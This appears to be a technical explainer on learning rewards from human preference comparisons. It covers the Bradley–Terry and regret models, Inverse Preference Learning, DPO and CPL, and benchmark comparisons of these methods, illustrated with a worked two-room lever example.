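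This is enough to distinguish the true reward in the two rooms from the shaped one, which gave −1 for right in A and 2 for either lever in B. The table also includes a third reward, which adds 3 to the true reward for every press.

| Reward | Total for segment one | Total for segment two | Probability of preferring segment one |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Shaped | 4 | 1 | 0.95 |
| True plus 3 | 8 | 7 | 0.73 |

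If the judge prefers segment one in seven comparisons out of ten, those labels are about 29 times as likely under the true reward as under the shaped one. Demonstrations from the same environment would not favour either reward, however many there were. The third reward makes the same predictions as the true one, because it adds equal amounts to segments of equal length. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes the same ambiguity and removes it by requiring the average reward to be zero, a convention that adds no information about the judge.

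Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best plan in the two rooms, where the agent presses levers forever, but it can when the agent is able to end the task. Suppose a robot gets −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step turns this into +1, and the best plan is then to avoid the goal for as long as possible. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks, partly because the timing of an ending can reveal what the task is.

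Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what each kind of data cannot reveal about the reward, even in unlimited amounts. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and can compare segments of any length, the labels determine the reward of every possible step exactly. For example, comparing one left press in B with an empty segment reveals the press's reward of 1. The labels also distinguish the two rewards on the slippery grid that averaged out to the same behaviour, because the judge sees where each step landed.

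Comparisons between complete runs are much less informative. If all the runs start in B and the judge discounts later rewards as the agent does, shaping adds 2 to every total and again has no effect on the judge's preferences. So comparisons help remove this ambiguity only if the designer shows the judge segments that begin or end in different places.

The result also depends on judges making errors at the rates the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Suppose a safe lever gives a reward of 0, and a gamble gives either −10 or an unknown prize, with equal chance. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A judge who never errs prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss in both cases, so these comparisons can't tell the two prizes apart. A Bradley–Terry judge sometimes gets the order wrong, and how often this happens reveals the size of the prize.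 But this judge would prefer the safe outcome to the win only about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize is 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is 11. Detecting that difference would take more labels than anyone is likely to collect, and real judges surely make careless mistakes more often than either rate.

### Judging totals or judging mistakes

All of this assumes that people judge a segment by the reward inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think this is often wrong. They imagine two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within its clip, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the first clip.

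They propose that people judge regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available:

regret(σ) = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ,aₜ)]

Here V\* and Q\* are the values under optimal behaviour. The preference probability is again a logistic function, but of the difference in regret, so the behaviour with lower regret is more likely to be preferred.

In the two rooms, a judge who goes by regret has no preference between the segments. Right is the best press in A and left is the best in B, so both segments have a regret of 0. The shaped reward also predicts a probability of 0.5. Shaping adds the same potential to V\* and Q\*, so it can't change the regret of any segment. If people judge by regret, comparisons of any length can't tell the two rewards apart, just as demonstrations can't.

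Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based labels identify the reward, but only in the sense that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one in the original environment. This is a weaker standard than the one Skalse's group uses. Summed-reward labels can fail to meet even this standard when the judge makes no errors, when runs can differ in length, or when segments have only one step and the discount factor is unknown.

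One study compared how well regret and summed reward explain people's preferences. Volunteers were taught the rewards in a delivery game, and 50 of them gave 1,812 preferences. The regret model typically assigned a probability of 57 per cent to a person's actual answer (a cross-entropy loss of 0.57), against 54 per cent for summed reward (0.62) and 50 per cent for tossing a coin (0.69). Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. With about 90 preferences or fewer, the regret model more often led to a near-optimal policy, while with 180 or more both models always did.

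Regret also brings back the planning problem, because V\* and Q\* depend on the reward the learner is still fitting. Knox and colleagues reduce the computation by precomputing the features that a set of fixed policies would collect from each state. For any candidate reward, the value of the best of these policies is a quick estimate of V\*.

Mistaking either model for the other can mislead the learner. Suppose the judge adds up rewards, and so prefers segment one 73 per cent of the time, but the learner assumes the judge compares regret. The learner must conclude that segment two contains a mistake that segment one doesn't, and the only action that could be that mistake is pressing right in A. An agent trained on that conclusion would stay in A forever and earn nothing.

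The opposite error is more common, since most methods assume that people judge by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the learner then recovers the optimal advantage, Q\* − V\*, and treats it as a reward. In the two rooms, this gives 0 for the best lever in each room, −0.5 for left in A and −1.5 for right in B. An agent that maximises these numbers behaves optimally, and it learns faster than it would from the true reward because the best action always has the highest immediate reward. This may explain why a poor model of human judgement has worked well in practice. But the learned advantage, like the one that unrestricted AIRL returns, stops working if someone rewires the levers.

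It can also fail without any rewiring if the agent can end the task. The invisible constant, together with ordinary errors, may leave the total around some loop slightly above zero, and without discounting the agent will then circle forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared planning with the learned advantage against taking the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and this bias correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Showing segments that continue after the task has ended, with a known reward of 0, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

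To judge regret, a person must know what the best action would have been, and a novice watching a chess game doesn't know that. *SP3O* (2026) argues that the regret model assumes judges understand all the dynamics of the environment, and proposes a model between the two.

Designers can also try to get people to judge the way the algorithm assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to compare clips by summed reward or by regret, and in both cases their answers moved towards the rule they had learned. When people learned the rule in one game and then judged another, only the summed-reward training carried over. The researchers suspect that working out regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring. Training people to use summed reward also made their answers more predictable, but the rewards learned from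 those answers performed comparatively poorly.

### Optimising a learned reward too hard

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what the judge has seen. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour the model scores highly, even when the score is wrong. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

After the single label in the earlier example, the reward model gives 0.5 for left in B and −0.5 for right in A. The judge has never seen anyone press right in B, so no label constrains the network's output there. If that output happens to be 3, the estimated value from B is 3.67 for moving back and forth between the rooms and only 1 for staying in B. The policy therefore moves back and forth and earns a true reward of 0, even though the reward model fits every label.

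Christiano and colleagues saw this happen when they collected all the labels at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies became extremely long and repeated the same moves. They fix this by continuing to ask for comparisons as the policy changes. In the two rooms, the judge would soon compare two presses of right with two presses of left in B, and the label would lower the guess of 3.

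Maximum-entropy IRL has this kind of check built in, because each gradient step lowers the reward of any lever that the learner's policy presses more often than the expert did. However, the check only pulls the policy back towards the expert, and only covers behaviour that the learner's search has found in the training environment. A stronger optimiser, or a change in what the levers do, can still expose errors in the reward.

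A preference-based learner can surpass what any person could do, but someone has to keep judging its new behaviour as it improves. An IRL learner can instead correct itself against a fixed set of demonstrations, though these become less useful once it can do better than the expert.

### Using both kinds of data

In principle, combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity only if each rules out reward functions that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues prove that it always helps in that case, but find that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities. If judges could compare segments of every length and followed the Bradley–Terry model, demonstrations would add no information about the reward. The practical reason to combine demonstrations with comparisons is that labels are limited and a demonstration can show the learner behaviour that it might take a very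 long time to find by itself.

The simplest combination is to rank the demonstrations. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which turns a ranking of demonstrations that may all be poor into comparisons between parts of them, and fits a reward to those comparisons. Suppose three people each start in B and press ten levers. The first presses left in B once, the second twice and the third three times. Someone ranks the third attempt best and the first worst. A reward that rises with each left press in B explains the ranking, and the best policy under that reward presses left all ten times.

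Without the ranking, maximum-entropy IRL would draw the opposite conclusion from the same three attempts. A random agent presses left in B 2.75 times on average, compared with only 2 for these people, so they seem to dislike it. T-REX's policies significantly outperformed the demonstrations in every test on two of three simulated robots. But T-REX relies on the trend continuing, so a person who wanted exactly four presses would get ten.

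Another approach is to learn from demonstrations first and then improve the result with comparisons, as Borja Ibarz and colleagues did for Atari games in 2018. Brown and colleagues call this the standard approach, but warn that the learner may forget information that only the demonstrations contained. Their own method, LEOPARD, trains on both throughout. It treats each good demonstration as chosen over everything the agent has done so far, so the denominator contains only trajectories the learner already has. It can also learn from failed demonstrations, which it ranks below the agent's behaviour. If the agent outperforms the demonstrator, the assumption that good demonstrations are better than everything the agent has done becomes false, and the learner has to rely on the comparisons to correct it.

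### Which kind of data works better?

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes that demonstrations take time and skill to produce, while a binary preference carries little information. Each such label supplies at most one bit. Asking people to rate each segment of behaviour, or to say how much better one is than another, yields more information for the same effort.

Brown and colleagues compared the two kinds of data by running LEOPARD on four simulated tasks with different mixtures of them. In the mixed conditions they used less of each kind, so that the learner did not get more data overall.

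| Task | Best feedback |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Good demonstrations only |
| Ant | Good demonstrations only |
| Half Cheetah | Good demonstrations and comparisons |
| Cliff Walking | All types, including failed demonstrations |

The results were noisy, but combining good demonstrations with comparisons consistently worked well. On every task, LEOPARD also beat the standard approach of learning from demonstrations first and then from comparisons.

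These results are weak evidence about whether a person should spend an hour giving demonstrations or comparisons. The researchers chose the amounts of data so that LEOPARD would do moderately well with either kind of feedback alone, and did not measure how long each would take to collect. The demonstrations also came from an agent trained on the true reward, and the comparisons came from a simulated judge that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so neither had the systematic errors that people make.

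## How does Inverse Preference Learning work?

Forward reward modelling uses the reward network's predictions only to train a Q-function, which then guides the policy. Such a system can have four separate networks (one for the reward, one for the policy and up to two for Q), and errors in the reward network spread to the others. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) drops the reward network and trains the Q-function directly on the labels.

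The name is easy to misread. Hejna and Sadigh write about an "expert", but they mean the judge who labels the comparisons. "Inverse" refers to the inverse Bellman operator, which turns a Q-function back into a reward. In its main version, the learner works offline from two sets of data:

- pairs of segments of equal length, each with a label saying which one the judge prefers
- unlabelled transitions (a state, an action and the next state) from recordings of some earlier policy, the reference policy π_ref

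If there are no extra recordings, the learner uses the transitions inside the segments.

### Fitting Q-values to labels

IPL keeps the Bradley–Terry model but replaces the reward in it with the implicit reward of the current Q-function:

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

P_Q(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = exp Σ₁ r_Q / (exp Σ₁ r_Q + exp Σ₂ r_Q)

Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the sums of the implicit rewards along each segment. The learner minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before, but adjusts Q-values instead of rewards.

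In the earlier comparison in the two rooms, segment one is two left presses in B, and segment two is a right press in A followed by a left press in B. Every Q-value and every V starts at zero, so the predicted probability is 0.5. All four presses end in B, so the V(B) terms cancel, and the totals differ by Q(B, left) − Q(A, right). If the judge prefers segment one, a gradient step of size 1 raises Q(B, left) to 0.5 and lowers Q(A, right) to −0.5. Forward reward modelling changed its rewards for these two presses by the same amounts.

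### Which value function to use

The inverse Bellman operator works for any policy, so a Q-function can fit the labels perfectly and still describe a bad policy. For example, the Q-values of an agent that presses levers at random imply the true rewards if V also belongs to that agent. To avoid this, Hejna and Sadigh take V from a reinforcement-learning algorithm that converges to the optimal policy.

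The network produces Q-values even for actions that never appear in the stored data. Setting V to the largest Q-value in each state would pick out whichever of these is most overestimated. IPL therefore estimates V from recorded actions only, in one of two ways.

The first comes from *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023), or XQL. It trains V to minimise the average of

e^z − z − 1, where z = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α

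over the recorded actions. Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives E[exp((Q − V)/α)] = 1, and therefore

V(s) = α log E[exp(Q(s,a)/α)]

where the average is over the actions that π_ref takes. This is the soft value function with an average in place of the sum. It belongs to an agent that pays a penalty for departing from π_ref, rather than one that gets a bonus for entropy. As *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) points out, the method never has to evaluate an action from outside the data.

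The second way comes from the Implicit Q-Learning algorithm, and Hejna and Sadigh use it in their main experiments. It fits V by minimising the squared error (Q − V)², weighted by τ when Q is above V and by 1 − τ when Q is below. The resulting V is an expectile, a kind of lopsided average. With τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the largest Q-value in the data.

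Suppose the Q-values in B are 2 for left and 0.5 for right, and the recordings contain both equally often. The two methods then give these values:

| Rule | V(B) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1.25 |
| XQL, α = 1 | 1.51 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.7 | 1.55 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.9 | 1.85 |
| XQL, α = 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Maximum | 2 |

Hejna and Sadigh use τ = 0.7, so their V is a cautious estimate that lies well below the maximum.

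### Why the loss needs a penalty

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how segments of equal length compare, but it does change the Q-values. In the two rooms, adding 1 to every reward raises every Q-value by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The labels therefore fit equally well if every Q-value rises by the same amount, however large. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms raise Q in each round until it reaches the maximum possible for the reward. If the implicit reward rises along with Q, that maximum keeps rising too.

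IPL prevents this by penalising the squared implicit reward:

L(Q) = −E[y log P_Q + (1 − y) log(1 − P_Q)] + λ E[r_Q(s,a)²]

The label y is 1 if the judge prefers σ₁ and 0 if they prefer σ₂. The first average is over the labelled pairs, and the second is over the transitions in both data sets. In Hejna and Sadigh's tests, setting λ to zero made the policies perform much worse, probably because the Q-values exploded.

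Many constants fit the labels, and the penalty determines which one is learned. If the labels determine everything else about the rewards in the two rooms and all four presses are equally common in the data, a weak penalty subtracts 0.25 from each true reward, giving 0.75 for left in B and −0.25 for the other presses. Every Q-value is then 0.5 too low, but the agent's decisions stay the same. If the agent can end the task, however, the constant can change which plan is best, and here it comes from the penalty, without any information from the judge.

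The penalty also limits how large the rewards become. Suppose the preference for segment one is the only label. Without a penalty, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards for left in B and right in A widens, so the gap grows without limit. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the four squared rewards, the gap that minimises the penalised loss is 0.67 for λ = 0.5 and 1.63 for λ = 0.1. The true gap is 1. With few labels, the size of the implicit rewards therefore depends heavily on the designer's choice of λ.

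### The whole algorithm

1. Draw a batch of labelled pairs and a batch of unlabelled transitions.
2. Adjust Q to reduce the penalised loss, with V held fixed.
3. Adjust V with the XQL or the expectile rule, using the transitions in both batches.
4. Repeat until Q and V settle.
5. Train the policy π to maximise the average of exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α) log π(a|s) over all the recorded actions.

The last step is weighted behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a Q-value above V. In room B, with the Q-values given earlier and α = 1, the XQL weights are 1.64 for left and 0.36 for right. The reference policy pressed each lever half the time, so the new policy presses left 82 per cent of the time. The cloning step gives no weight to actions that never appear in the recordings. In practice, Hejna and Sadigh train the policy alongside Q and V so that they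 can follow its progress.

IPL also gets more out of each label by training on random stretches of the labelled segments, such as 64 steps out of 100. This assumes that the judge's verdict on the whole segments also holds for the stretches, which it sometimes won't. IPL can also learn from rankings of several segments, or be combined with an algorithm that learns by acting in the environment.

### What the theorem guarantees

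Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges if two conditions hold. The reinforcement-learning algorithm it uses must converge to the optimal policy for any fixed reward, and the penalised loss must be strictly convex in the reward, so that exactly one reward, r\*, minimises it. IPL then converges to the optimal policy for r\*.

The proof uses the one-to-one match between rewards and Q-functions. For a fixed policy, the loss depends on Q only through the implicit reward, so minimising over Q is equivalent to minimising over rewards and gives r\*. Improving the policy changes which Q-function corresponds to r\*, but the next minimisation gives r\* again, so the policy improves as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward.

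A table of rewards fitted to the same labels with the same penalty would therefore also end up at r\*. So in theory, IPL finds the same reward as forward reward modelling, and any difference in performance comes from the networks and how they train. The theorem doesn't guarantee that r\* is the judge's true reward. Whether it is depends on the labels, the penalty and whether the judge really adds up rewards.

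The proof covers only problems small enough for a table. It also assumes that each round minimises the loss completely, but the practical algorithm takes one gradient step at a time. A squared penalty that covers every state and action makes the loss strictly convex, but in practice the penalty covers only those in the data. When transitions are random, the penalty is also biased in the same way as IQ-Learn's.

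### A reward that moves during training

In forward reward modelling, reward training can finish before policy training starts. In IPL, the implicit reward and the policy both change throughout training, which Hejna and Sadigh consider a core limitation because it sometimes makes learning unstable.

The first step in the two-room example shows how this happens. After the Q update, Q(B, left) is 0.5, Q(A, right) is −0.5 and V is still zero. The XQL rule, with α = 1 and recordings that contain each lever equally often, then raises V(B) to 0.28 and lowers V(A) to −0.22, and all four implicit rewards change.

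| Room and lever | Implicit reward after the Q update | After the V update |
|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 0.11 |
| A, right | −0.5 | −0.64 |
| B, left | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| B, right | 0 | 0.11 |

The prediction for the labelled pair is still 0.73, because the V terms cancel there, but predictions for other pairs have shifted even though the judge has given no new labels. For example, the predicted probability that the judge prefers two left presses in B to two right presses starting from B has fallen from 0.82 to 0.78. These shifts would do no harm if the learner minimised the loss completely after every V update. With single gradient steps, the learner has to fit Q to both the labels and a changing V. Hejna and Sadigh suggest looking for better ways to mix the two kinds of update.

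### One-step decisions and Direct Preference Optimization

At about the same time, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a similar shortcut for language models. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) treats a whole response y to a prompt x as a single action. There is no next state, so the inverse Bellman operator reduces to r = Q. The best policy under a penalty for departing from π_ref, here the model before preference training, is

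π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = α log (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But the judge compares two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy:

−log logistic(α log (π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − α log (π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

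where y₁ is the preferred response. Suppose training has doubled the probability of y₁ and halved that of y₂. With α = 1, the implicit rewards are 0.69 and −0.69, leaving out the shared term, so the model predicts that the judge prefers y₁ with probability 0.8.

Hejna and Sadigh show that IPL with the XQL rule gives the same formula as DPO when every segment has one step and both segments start in the same state. They therefore describe DPO as a special case of IPL. DPO doesn't need IPL's squared penalty to stop the rewards from drifting upwards, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes only the normalising term Z(x).

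A language model actually writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. With no discounting, the total reward of a segment is then

Σ α log (π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(first state) − V(last state).

V(first state) cancels because both responses start from the same prompt, and V(last state) is zero because no further reward is possible after a response ends. DPO's loss is therefore also correct token by token, although it determines each token's reward only up to potential shaping.

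A robot's segments usually start in different states and stop in the middle of the task, so neither V term drops out. Unlike DPO, IPL therefore needs a value function and a reinforcement-learning loop.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

The V terms also disappear if people judge by regret instead of summed reward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, build an algorithm on this assumption. Regret is the negative of the summed advantage, Q\* − V\*, and for a soft-optimal policy the advantage equals α log π(a|s). Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) therefore scores a segment by how probable its actions are under the policy:

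score(σ) = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The loss is −log logistic(score(σ⁺) − score(σ⁻)), where σ⁺ is the preferred segment and σ⁻ the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the actions in σ⁺ relative to those in σ⁻. CPL trains no reward, Q-function or value function, and it does no planning. Like DPO, it needs no penalty to stop the log-probabilities from drifting by a constant, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and adding 1 to every log-probability would make them add up to about 2.7.

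With unlimited labels from a judge who follows this regret model, CPL finds the soft-optimal policy for the judge's reward. Even with few labels, the policy it finds is soft-optimal for some reward, though perhaps not the judge's.

Choosing between IPL and CPL therefore partly means making an assumption about how the judge compares segments, and the preference for segment one over segment two shows how much that assumption matters. IPL gives left in B a positive reward x and right in A a reward of −x. Moving to B gives a reward of −x once, but pressing left there then gives x at every step. For an agent that plans perfectly, these balance when the discount factor is 0.5, and with any larger discount factor the agent leaves A. CPL treats the same label as evidence that pressing right in A was a mistake and pushes its probability towards zero, so the agent stays in A. If the judge added up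 rewards, this inference is wrong. If the judge compared regret, such a label would be close to random, and more labels would correct it.

With a finite set of labels, CPL can also favour actions that nobody has compared. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, in which the judge has compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes an action the judge has never seen. They fix this by multiplying the score of the rejected segment by a number below 1. With a multiplier of 0.5 and α = 1, the losses become 0.88 and 1.43, so training favours the policy that keeps to the compared actions. They also often start by cloning the behaviour in the segments, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

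CPL requires the learner to assume how strongly the judge discounts later steps, which is hard to find out. It also uses a lot of memory on long segments because the loss covers every step at once.

| Method | What the judge compares | What the learner trains offline |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reward modelling | Summed reward | Reward, Q, V and policy |
| IPL | Summed reward | Q, V and policy |
| CPL | Regret | Policy |
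| DPO | Reward of a whole response | Policy |

Other offline methods also work without a reward model. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists several, including FTB, which uses a diffusion model to generate new trajectories that the judge should prefer. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) extend CPL in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. They add a label saying whether each segment is safe, and train a policy on both kinds of label without a model of reward or danger.

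### Does IPL recover the judge's reward?

Anyone with a trained Q-function, a value function and some transitions can compute IPL's implicit reward, but this does not show whether the reward resembles what the judge wanted.

IPL can narrow down the true reward further than IQ-Learn can. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that IQ-Learn's penalty only selects one of the rewards that differ by potential shaping. Comparisons of summed reward can rule out shaping, so with enough suitable labels and a weak penalty, IPL's r\* would be the true reward plus a constant. But some of Hejna and Sadigh's tasks have only 100 labels, so the learned reward still depends heavily on the penalty and the network.

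Hejna and Sadigh score the policies that IPL produces, not the rewards. There seems to be no published test of whether its implicit rewards match a known true reward, or whether they still work after the environment changes.

Researchers have run the first kind of test on related methods that learn from demonstrations, as Garg and colleagues did with IQ-Learn on the hopping robot. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (2024), which uses a learned model to predict the next state, also reports a positive correlation with the true reward on a simulated running task. *SPRINQL* (2024) runs a harder test on five simulated robots. It adds increasing noise to a trained agent's actions, so that the behaviour ranges from good to bad, and compares the recovered rewards with the true ones. SPRINQL's rewards rose linearly with the true ones on all five robots, but a version close to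 IQ-Learn failed on some, so a good correlation on one robot is weak evidence for a whole family of methods.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model for language models. Both fitted the training labels about equally well, but on five test sets that differed from the training data, the implicit reward was less accurate at picking the preferred answer, by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at worst. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also reports that implicit reward models often generalise worse. IPL computes its reward from Q and V networks, not from a language model's probabilities, so it may not share this weakness, but that would need to be tested.

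Another problem for transfer is that the formula for the implicit reward contains the next state, so its output changes when the transitions do. Suppose IPL has found the optimal Q-values in the two rooms, which are 0.5 and 1 for left and right in A, and 2 and 0.5 for left and right in B. Someone then rewires both rooms so that left moves the agent and right keeps it in place. If the learner applies the formula to transitions from the rewired rooms, it gets rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 in A, and 1.5 and −0.5 in B. The true rewards are 0 and 0 in A, and 1 and 0 in B. An agent that maximises the recomputed rewards presses right in A forever and earns nothing, just as the behaviour clone did. After any change to the transitions, the old Q-function still solves the Bellman equation for the recomputed rewards by construction, so maximising them always gives the old policy.

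The learner can avoid this by computing and storing the rewards from the old transitions before anything changes. In a large problem, that means training a separate network to predict the rewards, as Garg and colleagues suggest for IQ-Learn. For IPL, this would bring back the reward network that the method was designed to remove.

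## How well does Inverse Preference Learning perform as a baseline?

In its original tests, IPL scored about as well as a much larger method and slightly worse than a well-tuned reward model. It has mostly done worse in later papers that use it as a baseline, partly because those papers use fewer labels or harder data.

### The original tests

Hejna and Sadigh used eight datasets of recordings with preference labels from people. Four come from two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, whose task is to move forward. In the other four, people operate a simulated robot arm to lift a cube or move a can. Each dataset has 100 or 500 labelled pairs of segments.

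The main comparison was with Preference Transformer, which Changyeon Kim and colleagues published in 2023. Its reward for a step can depend on everything earlier in the segment. Hejna and Sadigh also trained a plain reward model, whose reward depends only on the current state and action. All three methods used Implicit Q-Learning to train the policy, so they differed mainly in where the reward came from. For the hopper and walker, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For the arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

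| Recordings | Labels | Preference Transformer | Plain reward model, tuned | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained | 500 | 84.5 | 70.2 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert | 100 | 69.0 | 103.0 | 74.5 |
| Walker, half-trained | 500 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 59.9 |
| Walker, half-trained and expert | 100 | 110.1 | 109.1 | 108.5 |
| Cube, skilled operators | 100 | 91.8 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| Cube, mixed operators | 500 | 86.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
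| Can, skilled operators | 100 | 69.7 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| Can, mixed operators | 500 | 50.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Average | | 79.2 | 83.7 | 79.2 |

IPL beat Preference Transformer on five of the eight datasets, once by less than half a point, and their averages are the same. IPL has about a tenth as many parameters (278,537 against 2,942,218), but only a fifth fewer than the plain reward model, which has 348,426. Parameter count hardly matters at this scale, since each training run fits on a single CPU core.

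Hejna and Sadigh say IPL matched or beat their plain reward model on six of the eight sets, counting near-ties as matches. IPL scored higher on two of those six and up to three points lower on the other four. It scored 9 and 28 points lower on the remaining two sets, which is why its average is lower.

Such comparisons depend on how the baseline is trained, as the plain reward model's results show. In Kim's paper it averaged 68. Hejna and Sadigh tuned its training and showed it random stretches of the labelled segments, as they did for IPL, and its average rose to 84. Its score on the half-trained hopper rose from 12 to 70. IPL's average is therefore 12 points above that of the version in Kim's paper but 5 points below that of the tuned version.

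IPL's results also varied the least across training runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8, compared with 8.2 for the tuned reward model and 9.1 for Preference Transformer. But more than half of the reward model's average comes from the half-trained hopper, where its standard deviation was 35. On the other seven sets, the reward model averaged 4.4 and IPL 4.5.

### What IPL depends on

Without the penalty on the squared implicit reward, IPL's score on the half-trained hopper fell from 73.6 to 10.4, and its average over all eight sets fell from 79 to 38. The exact strength of the penalty, λ, matters much less. Hejna and Sadigh found that in many cases only a large change in λ affected the results.

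Training on random stretches of the segments helped less, and unevenly. Without it, the average score fell to 74, mostly because the score on the hopper with expert recordings dropped from 75 to 51. Replacing Implicit Q-Learning with XQL lowered the average to 73, though it raised the score on the half-trained hopper to 80.

Hejna and Sadigh used MetaWorld, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, to measure how performance changes with the number of labels. A script replaced the human judges and always preferred the segment with the larger true reward. The table gives the average success rate over five tasks, in per cent.

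| Labelled pairs | Plain reward model | IPL |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 49 |
| 2,000 | 46 | 55 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 63 |

The two methods perform similarly except at 2,000 labels. Most of that gap comes from one task, sliding a plate, where the reward model fell from 57 per cent to 24 per cent, then recovered to 55 per cent with 4,000 labels. The most likely explanation is an unlucky draw of pairs or training runs.

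These figures are also more flattering than the ones for human labels, because they take the best point on each learning curve instead of the end. IPL often peaks early and then gets worse, and someone training a real robot wouldn't know when to stop to catch that peak. Hejna and Sadigh attribute the decline to IPL's reward changing during training.

IPL's advantage was clearest with tiny networks. Hejna and Sadigh gave IPL and the reward-model method about 14,000 parameters each, using a different policy learner that needs fewer networks. With 500 labels, IPL opened a drawer in 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 13 per cent for the reward-model method. But the reward-model method was better at pressing a button with every number of labels tested.

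### Ten labels

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested IPL on four MetaWorld tasks and the same four hopper and walker sets, with only ten labelled pairs per task. The labels came from a script, except on the half-trained hopper, where people labelled the pairs because scripted labels had not worked for any of the baselines.

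The table shows averages of the individual scores. The methods in its last four rows use no preference labels. Three of those rows come from a separate test in which Luu and colleagues trained policies on deliberately wrong rewards.

| Method | How it works | Hopper and walker | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOTP | Labels more pairs using a video model, then fits a reward | 92.8 | 67.6 |
| FTB | Generates better trajectories with a diffusion model | 85.4 | 48.6 |
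| LiRE | Arranges segments in a ranked list, then fits a reward | 84.9 | 64.0 |
| P-IQL | Fits a plain reward model | 65.3 | 31.0 |
| SURF | Labels more pairs using its own reward model | 60.7 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | Moves the policy towards the preferred actions, no reward model | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| IPL | Fits a Q-function, no reward model | 46.4 | 42.4 |
| CPL | Fits a policy, no reward model | 26.8 | 42.4 |
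| APPO | Fits a reward, then a cautious Q-function | 21.5 | 51.6 |
| True reward | | 93.6 | 71.0 |
| Random reward | | 58.3 | 48.7 |
| Zero reward | | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Negated true reward | | 9.6 | 34.2 |

The results only partly support Luu and colleagues' conclusion that methods with an explicit reward model hold up better when labels are scarce. On the hopper and walker, P-IQL beat IPL by 19 points, as their conclusion would predict. But on MetaWorld, IPL beat P-IQL by 11 points, and so did CPL. APPO also has a reward model, yet it did worst of all on the hopper and walker.

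Given the bottom rows, comparisons between the weaker methods seem fairly uninformative. On both groups of tasks, IPL scored below Implicit Q-Learning trained with a reward of zero, which gives every recorded action the same weight and so amounts to behaviour cloning. With ten labels, IPL therefore did worse than a method that ignores the labels and copies the recordings. P-IQL did worse still on MetaWorld, where it scored below even training on the negated true reward.

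IPL does learn from labels when it has enough of them. In the original tests on the same four hopper and walker sets, with 100 or 500 human labels, it averaged 79, far above the 50 for a zero reward but below the 88 for the tuned reward model. Luu and colleagues found that P-IQL needed roughly 50 to 100 labels to match training on the true reward in this group, and about 1,000 on MetaWorld.

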